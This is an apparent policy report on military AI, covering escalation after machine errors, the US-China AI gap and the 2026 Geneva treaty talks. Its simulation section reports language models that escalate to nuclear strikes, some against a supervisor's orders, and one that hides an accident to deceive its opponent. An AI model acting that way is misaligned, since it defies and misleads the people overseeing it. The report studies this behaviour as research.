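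Some Chinese scholars have called the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity". Unintended escalation of this kind would require both sides to let their weapons return fire without human approval, in places where their forces often meet, at a time when neither side wants a war. CNAS expects that people would still decide how to respond to most incidents. Small, slow clashes would give them time to decide.

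A drone that keeps operating after losing its radio link could be harder to stop, because it cannot receive an order to cease fire. CNAS compares this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815 because news of a peace treaty had not reached them. A drone with two hours of fuel can keep fighting for only two hours, but an attack in that time might end a truce.

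### What happened after past errors

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the error. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and US-Soviet relations were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to advise his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, and ground radars found no missiles. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new system.

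A warning from Petrov probably would not have been enough to start a nuclear war, though he is often credited with preventing one. His superiors would still have had to believe it and order a launch. But the episode shows how a person who doubts a machine can stop an error before anyone uses force. Better software could weaken this check. Earlier research cited by Lauren Kahn and colleagues found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently accurate, so an officer with a more dependable system might have passed on the alarm.

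In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misread their combat system's accurate data and shot down the Iranian airliner described earlier. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the crew fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Iran's government called the attack deliberate, the most dangerous interpretation of the error, but did not respond with a major attack on American forces. Two weeks after the shootdown, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

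Iran was exhausted after eight years of war with Iraq and far weaker than the United States. Some historians think the US shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 helped persuade Iran's leaders that Washington was about to join the war against them. If so, mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack made them more cautious. A stronger state, or one with less to lose, might have reacted very differently.

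During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries twice shot down aircraft from their own side. In March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew, who had very little time to check, fired and killed both men on board. In April, another Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Britain and the United States were allies and could investigate together, so neither had any reason to retaliate.

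A less famous incident in the same campaign more closely resembles escalation. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. Like the rival's admirals in the frigate example, the pilot defended himself before anyone had established that there had been a mistake, even though he and the Patriot's crew were on the same side.

These accidents are too few to show how often errors escalate. Those who study such cases may also overlook errors that did lead to fighting, because historians classify them as causes of a war. In August 1964 the crews of two American destroyers off North Vietnam misread radar and sonar signals at night in bad weather and reported a torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. The commander on the scene expressed doubts within hours, but President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam the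 same day, and Congress soon gave him broad authority to use force.

Johnson's government was already considering a larger war, and North Vietnamese boats really had attacked one of the ships two days earlier. The false report gave the government an occasion to act, but without it the government might well have found another. Errors seem most likely to cause escalation when the leaders who hear of them are already close to fighting. The mistakes in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran provide little evidence about this danger because the states and armed groups involved were already at war.

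### Wargames with human players

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players represented governments in a future confrontation in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies. Both sides had autonomous weapons, and players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces.

In the game, some players gave their weapons more autonomy to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation the players had not intended. The game also suggested that crewed ships and aircraft may deter a rival better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attack on them would kill people and so commit their government to respond.

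The use of autonomy as a signal is the most interesting result, because leaders might take people out of the decision just when an error would be most dangerous. But RAND presented its work as exploratory, and a single game cannot show how often escalation would occur. The designers also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so the game is better evidence of how people might use such weapons than of how often the weapons would fail.

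Players in a wargame also face no real losses, which might make them more reckless than real leaders, or more willing to try an interesting move. Automation may add to the effect. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by John Emery of earlier wargames, which found that games with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in the use of nuclear weapons. Emery attributed this to computer models that left out non-material costs, and argued that players feel the weight of a decision only when a game is realistic enough.

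### Simulations with language models

Rivera and colleagues ran a simulation without human players. Eight imaginary countries, all run by the same language model, interacted for 14 turns of one day each. Every turn, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios. One began with an invasion, one with a cyberattack, and one with no conflict.

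All five models showed some escalation, and most escalated even in the scenario without a conflict. They tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues caution that the wording of the instructions they gave the models probably affected the results.

These models date from 2023, and their makers have since replaced them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Better reasoning did not remove it, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The paper also notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalation in the earlier simulations, so the concern is rare, sudden escalation rather than constant aggression.

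Simulations of this kind need a human comparison because human players also escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

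The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them first write out a discussion among the imaginary players or simply state the team's actions. A finding that "AI is more aggressive than people" may therefore result partly from the instructions the models were given. The models could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and personal preferences.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens after an error, because its game includes accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ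 from what they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, which could be a threat or the movement of weapons, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced was informed of the accident. If the chance is 10 per cent each time, 20 such actions give an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

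By Payne's count, 95 per cent of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting. The real figure may be a little lower, because he counts every action above a certain level of severity, and two of those are threats rather than strikes. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a less severe action by GPT-5.2 into an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A few of the paper's footnotes describe these two attacks as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text repeatedly gives the milder actions it had picked.

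Accidents caused two of the three worst outcomes, but only after GPT-5.2 had chosen to start a campaign of nuclear strikes in one game and to issue a final nuclear warning in the other. An accident early in a calm week would have had to escalate the conflict much more to produce the same outcome. Only three of the 21 games had no accidents, too few to tell whether accidents made escalation more likely overall.

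A model that had an accident could say so in a public statement, but the private reasoning of some models shows that they decided to exploit it instead. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to use this "madman" image to keep the territory it had gained. Human leaders could be tempted to do the same. If the frigate's government finds that its rival has become more cautious since losing the aircraft, it may prefer not to explain the error.

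Time pressure made a large difference to one model, GPT-5.2, which reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. In one of those scenarios, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy their government.

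The rules also favoured escalation. The side that chose the more severe action in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. This probably partly explains why no model in Payne's study chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The game left out voters, allies and the deaths of relatives, which would have made restraint more valuable. Payne compared the models with theories of strategy but not with people playing under the same rules, and he says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

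A more basic reason for caution is that these simulations have no bearing on how often weapons misidentify targets. A language model that plays a president is very different from the vision model in a drone, which only labels images. The simulations are relevant only to how a government responds to such an error, and only if its officials take advice from a language model. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let such models make nuclear decisions. Rivera and colleagues think it more likely, and safer, that models will only advise people, but they warn that officials might come to follow a model's proposals with little thought. In the frigate example, an admiral might ask a decision support system for options ten minutes after losing the aircraft and accept the first one listed.

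### Whether blaming the machine offers a way out

Software could also make a crisis easier to end. A government that wants to avoid a war can say that its weapon malfunctioned, and the other side can accept this without appearing weak, because no enemy officer chose to kill its people. Restraint is easier still if the machine's error destroys only another machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off strikes on Iran and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that security professionals in wargames responded less severely to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

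Iran shot that drone down on purpose, so the case shows how leaders react when nobody dies, not how they react to a machine's mistake. Survey experiments offer indirect evidence on that question. Schwartz and Horowitz, whose 2025 work Payne summarises, found that people may take a nuclear threat more seriously when an automated system backs it, because the government has less control over what happens. The belief that a government lacks full control of a weapon should also make its claim of an accident more plausible, but it could persuade a rival to destroy the weapon before it fires again.

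An excuse for a mistaken attack has to come quickly, but governments are often slow to admit mistakes. After its air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, Iran denied responsibility for three days. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran for the strike on the school in Minab. In both cases the government had embarrassing facts to hide, and it might not have known them all. Software can add to the delay, because engineers may need weeks to find out why a model mislabelled a target.

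A rival also has reason to doubt the excuse, since a government that attacked on purpose could say the same thing. An apology is more convincing when the government making it has to give something up. The frigate's government could switch off automatic fire throughout its fleet, pay the families, or let the rival's experts examine the ship's records. Sharing the records would be the strongest proof, but it would also show the rival how to fool the software. A hotline would let the two governments talk within minutes, though it would not by itself make either believe the other.

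Much of the thinking about whether machine errors lead to escalation is still guesswork. Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, told VOA in November 2026 that there were still no concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. He expects AI mistakes to keep killing people until one is catastrophic enough to make everyone reconsider.

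A useful scenario would specify the place, the weapons on each side, and which of them may fire without approval. It would also give how many minutes each headquarters needs to learn what happened, and how many it has before its forces must act or lose the chance. If learning what happened takes longer than the time available, officers will have to respond to an error before they can recognise it. Armed forces could measure both times in exercises, and could give officers longer to decide by keeping automatic weapons further apart.

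## How close the United States, China and Russia are in military AI

A government that believes it has a long lead over its rivals has time to finish testing its military AI. But most published estimates of the gap between the United States and China compare civilian language models, which don't recognise tanks or steer drones. A comparison of armed forces would also have to cover the chips, data and money behind their AI, the weapons and targeting software in service, and how well troops have learned to use them. A country that leads in one of these areas can trail in another.

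### Civilian models

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that, by this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so the lag was at least five months.

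Epoch AI published a different figure in May 2026. The best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed one controls who uses it. The four-month gap does not measure how far China trails the United States. Several of the strongest open models are Chinese, but Alibaba also sells access to closed models, and OpenAI has released an open one. If Moonshot stopped publishing its best model, the gap between open and closed models would widen even though China's models were no worse. Open models also help Russia, whose staff officers can download Kimi K2.6 if they have the chips to run it.

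Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking in July 2026. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about any other capability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months by its own measure, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

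Results for a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, depended heavily on the test. In one ranking it beat two leading American models and trailed only the two newest, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. The same month, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested the model's ability to attack a simulated company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models were able to run arbitrary code on the target for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did so.

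Stanford University's AI Index 2026 gives one of the smallest gaps. It put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March, MeriTalk reports. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the two ratings as 1,503 and 1,464. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The 2.7 per cent figure means little, because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would cut it to 1.6 per cent without changing how often voters prefer each model.

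Most of the recent estimates given in months put Chinese AI models four to nine months behind American ones. CAISI, the American testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the gap might grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models.

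### Chips, money and data

The American lead in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China, and that Chinese models are six and a half months behind. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that a 16-fold advantage in computing for training would normally produce a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

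Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Private AI investment is also higher in the United States. Heffernan puts it at $285.9 billion in 2025, compared with $12.4 billion in China, but notes that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison.

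A shortage of chips limits large models that summarise intelligence or draft plans for thousands of users much more than it limits vision models small enough to run on a drone. The drone models take far less computing power to train, and China has more than enough for that. The main shortage in target recognition is of labelled pictures of enemy equipment.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, published in ChinaTalk, that raw data does not easily become the specialised data that developers now need, so China's surveillance system gives it less of an advantage than people often assume. She is writing about language models, but the point applies even more strongly to weapons, because street cameras in China do not record American destroyers. Ukraine has a stronger claim to a data advantage. The founder of OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews,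 told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. Most of that footage shows Russian vehicles and positions on land, however, so it would help the United States less in a naval war with China.

### Drones, swarms and targeting software in service

The United States has the best-documented targeting software. Its forces used the Maven Smart System on a large scale against Iran, while China has no comparable record of combat use. The United States has been slower with cheap drones. In 2023 the Pentagon set out to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 through its Replicator programme, but it reportedly delivered only hundreds. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, so China could probably expand military production faster than the United States in a long war. Greater production capacity is not evidence that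 Chinese drones are better at choosing targets.

Both countries have also demonstrated swarms. In 2020 a Chinese state research institute released a video of small attack drones launching from tubes on a truck. Launching many drones together is much easier than getting them to cooperate, so a parade or a launch video doesn't show whether a country's drones can cooperate. In his interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre distinguished 10,000 drones that each look for their own target from 10,000 that work as a group, attack from several directions at once and repair their communications network when some are lost. He said that even the drones in Ukraine were mostly remotely controlled and did not really cooperate.

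Scharre also said that in most tactical revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology mattered more than having it first. Slow adoption can cancel a lead in the laboratory. Suppose an American company develops a better recognition model in January and the US military takes 24 months to bring it into service. A Chinese company matches the model in July, and its military takes 15 months. China then fields its model three months before the United States, despite having developed it six months later. Nobody outside the two governments knows the real delays for most weapons, so a six-month gap between language models is not enough to predict which side will have the better drone.

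### What China's military buys and what its experts worry about

The most detailed public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from contracts. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among some 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. It estimated that the People's Liberation Army spent more than $1.6 billion a year on such equipment. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, which suggests that the military can draw on civilian expertise. Fedasiuk, who co-wrote the study, now argues that China has caught up in civilian AI models.

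CSET's $1.6 billion is not directly comparable with the $5 billion that Bloomberg counted in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, because CSET counted equipment and Bloomberg counted research and development. China also keeps its most secret contracts out of the public records. A contract for target recognition software shows what the army wanted, but not whether the software worked. A later CSET study of nearly 3,000 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 found that state-owned arms companies and research institutes were still the leading suppliers, alongside many newer private companies, but it also could not show how well the AI they sold to the army performed.

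Chinese experts write less confidently about military AI than the government does in its official plans. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The experts worried that the army had trouble collecting and managing military data, that its sensors and networks were inadequate, and that it could not test AI systems well enough to trust them. American developers had the same problems with Maven. China also has almost no modern combat data, because it last fought a major war in 1979. The articles appeared before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, but a better language model would not supply the missing combat data. Some of the experts may also have exaggerated the problems to win funding for solving them.

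The Pentagon's annual reports on China's armed forces have repeatedly described another weakness, which Chinese military writers call the "five incapables". By this account, some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with the unexpected. Decision support software would appeal to an army with such commanders, but they would also be the least able to notice when it was wrong.

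States' interest in military AI is easier to document than their capability. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies had long sought to use AI for both defence and attack, which describes their aims rather than what they can do. Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, and central policy documents are a common source of the mistake.

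### Russia's combat experience and imported parts

Russia is far behind in civilian AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the United States and China as far ahead of every other country. Russia also depends on foreign parts, such as the Nvidia computer that Ukrainian investigators found in the drone wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. Chinese companies supply much of the rest, including motors, electronics and fibre-optic cable. In October 2024 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over the Garpiya, a long-range attack drone. The Treasury said that Russian experts had designed the drone and that Chinese factories produced it for use against Ukraine.

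Russia has wartime practice that China lacks. Its army has spent years fighting an enemy that jams its signals, hides, and copies its methods, and in 2024 it set up a specialised drone organisation, Rubikon, that develops tactics and trains other units. A soldier who knows when to distrust a guidance system can get more from a mediocre model than a beginner can from a good one. Ukraine has the same experience and probably better-organised data, thanks to its drone footage. Israel has used targeting software in combat more than almost any other country, but its opponents in Gaza had no air force and far less electronic warfare equipment than Russia has, so its experience would be a poor guide to a war between great powers.

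Russia could pass some of this knowledge to China. Kempkey and colleagues write that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already have a working network for exchanging military knowledge, and that battle-tested AI is already spreading. In Ukraine, Russia has filmed American-made Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles under fire, from the angles and through the smoke that a drone would encounter. China could not easily get such footage any other way. The footage would help China recognise American armour, although a war over Taiwan would depend more on ships and aircraft.

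### Why test scores reveal little about target identification

Two models that appear equal on a popular test can differ widely in capability, as the American testing centre CAISI found when it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. These scores, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 (China) | Claude Opus 4.8 (US) | Claude Mythos Preview (US) |
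|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, public science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, public programming tasks | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| PortBench, unpublished programming tasks | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |

All three models score close to the maximum on the science questions, so that test can hardly separate them. On PortBench, which no developer could have trained on because CAISI keeps it private, Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high as the Chinese model. Leaked questions may explain part of the difference between the two results, and PortBench's harder tasks probably explain some of it too. According to crypto.news, the gap between American and Chinese models on three popular tests shrank from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023 to between 0.3 and 3.7 points by the end of 2024. Some of that narrowing was real progress by Chinese developers, but some of it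 came from the tests becoming too easy to separate the best models from both countries.

None of these tests includes images of military targets. On Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning, open models trail closed ones by about seven months, but the test uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled and includes no camouflage or decoys.

A useful military comparison would measure how often each side's software detects the other's equipment, and how often it raises false alarms, in infrared and radar images taken where the two might fight. Armed forces keep such images secret because publishing them would reveal what their sensors can see and help an enemy disguise its equipment better. Results also depend on location. Maven's reported success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines. That drop within one American programme is larger than most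 gaps between American and Chinese models on public tests. A country with the weaker general model could still identify targets better in the Taiwan Strait if it had more images of the ships there.

### How secrecy makes a rival look stronger

Scharre told Rodriguez that a state has no good way to find out whether its swarming algorithm is better than a rival's without fighting. Planners who cannot measure a threat often prepare for the worst plausible case. Suppose two states each have 1,000 effective drones, and each estimates that the other has between 800 and 1,200. If both prepare for 1,200, both buy 200 more. The following year each sees the other's purchases, raises its estimate to between 1,000 and 1,400, and buys again, even though neither was ever behind.

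Governments and companies add to the error in estimates of the gap. An army wants its rivals to believe its weapons work, and a ministry asking for money has little reason to describe a rival as weak. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Both Chinese officials and American advocates of higher spending can easily quote that figure.

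Secrecy can also lead governments to underestimate a military. Many Western officials expected Kyiv to fall within days in February 2022 because they overrated Russia's army and underrated Ukraine's. Underestimates create a different danger. Scharre writes that disagreement about who is stronger is one cause of war, and a government that overrates its own AI may attack because it thinks it can win. He adds that AI could also reduce surprise. Before the 2022 invasion, American intelligence detected Russia's preparations and told allies about them. Better analysis of satellite images would make such preparations harder to hide, but it would reveal the movement of troops and launchers, not the quality of their software.

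### Whether a narrow gap is more dangerous

In the race models, a state cuts safety most when a hostile rival is close behind. Dario Amodei made a practical version of this argument in September 2026, in a passage that Qian quotes. He wrote that if democracies slow their AI development by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". His company, Anthropic, wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly by closing loopholes in export controls. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell further behind.

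The opposing argument is that a large lead could tempt its holder to threaten or attack while the advantage lasts, or frighten the weaker side into taking risks. The Cuban missile crisis supports the claim about the weaker side. By late 1961 the United States knew it was ahead of the Soviet Union in intercontinental missiles. A year later Nikita Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within reach of American cities. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to protect Cuba, but most think he was partly trying to make up for Soviet weakness. The evidence that a lead tempts its holder is weaker. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although some Americans urged it to.

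Statistical studies tend to find war less likely when one state is much stronger than the other. Stuart Bremer's "Dangerous Dyads" (1992), which covered pairs of states between 1816 and 1965, found war more likely when neither side was overwhelmingly stronger. But Bremer measured overall national power, and a weak state may give in to threats without fighting. His result therefore cannot show whether a six-month lead in AI makes war more or less likely, or whether it leads governments to test their weapons better.

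A lead in AI makes weapons safer only if a government uses the extra time for trials. The United States leads in civilian AI models and has many times China's computing power, yet Pete Hegseth told his officials that moving too slowly was the greater risk. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. She concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way will never consider its lead large enough to slow down.

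If closeness causes states to cut corners, testing should weaken after news that a rival has caught up and recover when the gap widens. The timing of events in 2025 fits the first half of that prediction. DeepSeek alarmed American officials in January, and Hegseth halved the Pentagon's operational test office in May, though the cut was not about AI alone. Russia fits a different prediction, that a very hostile state far behind its rivals may become desperate enough to use a risky technology. If Ukrainian investigators are right, Russia tested autonomous drones against a city, but being in the fifth year of a war could also explain that decision. To separate these causes, researchers would need several years of dated test plans for similar weapons to compare with changes in the gap. No government has published such records.

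The effect of a lead also depends on what the better software can find. If the United States were two years ahead in recognising tanks, it would have time to test the software in winter, and China would have little reason to panic. An equal lead in tracking mobile nuclear launchers would be much more dangerous, because it could threaten China's ability to retaliate.

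## Whether international agreements can reduce the danger

Suppose a frigate in a disputed strait mistakenly shoots down a rival's patrol aircraft. A treaty that kept unpredictable weapons off warships might have prevented the shot, but it would not help the rival's admirals, who have minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate. They need a way to reach the other side and a reason to believe what they hear. If a government is about to cancel winter trials of its weapons because it expects its rival to do the same, neither the treaty nor a telephone line would help much. It needs some assurance that the rival is still testing.

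### What a treaty would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has made the best-known proposal for a treaty. In its statement to the UN's expert group, *Future generations must be protected from the serious risks* (2024), the ICRC asks states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to attack people, and to restrict all others. It considers a weapon unpredictable if users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain what it will do. The restrictions would confine the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, limit how long and how widely they may search, keep them away from civilians, and require a person who can intervene.

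Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, which is the reason for these limits. A ship's Phalanx gun would probably meet the limits, but a drone that searches a town for tanks probably would not.

Tests of target identification support limits on use more than they support a ban on unpredictable models. In the earlier example, most of the software's alarms on roads were false, but hardly any of its alarms at sea were, so whether it counted as unpredictable depended on where an army meant to use it. The ban on attacking people has a different justification, which is that a camera can easily find a person, but the picture may not show whether he is a soldier, a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender.

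### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The parties have not restricted a new type of weapon since the mid-1990s, although in 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions.

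In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. The agreement required concessions on human control. The draft under discussion in March had called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. At the September session, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, RBC-Ukraine reports.

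Support for a treaty was nevertheless growing. On 29 October, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups. A similar resolution had won 156 votes a year earlier, but the earlier text called only for work on the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The ICRC describes the new one as a call to negotiate. Such resolutions pass by majority vote and are not binding. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 supporters are outside it and could not take part in its decisions in Geneva.

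The convention's parties began their five-yearly review conference there on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with two other organisations, asked for a mandate to finish the work in one year.

The talks ended on Saturday 21 November with a weaker agreement, which gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports.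 She is right, but the group must also work by consensus, so opponents of a treaty will have another chance to stop it in 2028.

News reports differ on who prevented a treaty mandate. Campaigners complained of obstruction "largely by Russia", according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, carried by WFTV. Reuters named the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, according to Khaama Press. News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reported that the advocacy group Lex International had also listed India before the conference.

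According to the Guardian's account, relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats said that Russia deliberately stalled from the first day, while the American delegates sought a statement everyone could accept but resisted a binding treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. The account also lists European and NATO countries among those supporting a new protocol or open to one, which makes sense only if some of them would have accepted a treaty despite preferring a non-binding agreement.

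The few official statements on record support parts of this. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate accepted the rules of procedure only on condition that campaign groups did not accuse governments of anything. Otherwise, he said, the decision would be "null and void", according to a machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That fits the reports of procedural obstruction, although he was objecting to what observers might say, not to rules on weapons. In a 2025 statement the United States, which has a veto in the expert group, called the group "the best forum" for work on these weapons.

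Russia probably did the most to obstruct the conference, but its consent alone would probably not have produced a treaty mandate. Under a consensus rule, other opponents can stay quiet while one state objects. RBC-Ukraine reports that the United States had suggested taking five years just to agree on a mandate.

The Guardian described China as one of the countries open to a protocol, but this position may require China to give up little. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, China proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once they start, and few armies would want such a weapon.

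### The case that existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty start from the undisputed point that international humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. An army must distinguish between civilians and combatants, must not attack if it expects excessive civilian harm, and must take feasible precautions. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani set out the American case in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). American officials argue that these duties already require human judgment, and that commanders and operators remain accountable whatever the machine does. They also reject any single standard of control, because a gun that defends a base against drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

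Existing law sets no maximum error rate, and each government reviews its own weapons, usually in secret. A government that fears a rival can therefore decide for itself that a hurried test was a sufficient precaution.

American officials also argue that fixed standards would handicap armies that obey them against adversaries that face no such limits. A treaty would bind any adversary that joined it, so this objection applies only to adversaries that cheat or stay out.

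Mako and Al-Thani doubt that flexible human judgment survives a long war. They cite reports from Gaza that officers spent about 20 seconds on each name. They suggest minimum procedures for reviewing targets, software that better explains its recommendations, and stricter control of high-risk functions. The Pentagon could adopt all of these without a treaty.

Another American objection is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover much of military AI. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the State Department argued that such a treaty would hold back useful, even life-saving, technology in countries that complied, and would not address faulty algorithms elsewhere. The American strike on the school in Minab supports the second point. The planners used decision support software and people fired the missiles, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered the attack.

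### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would also work only if both sides answered. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

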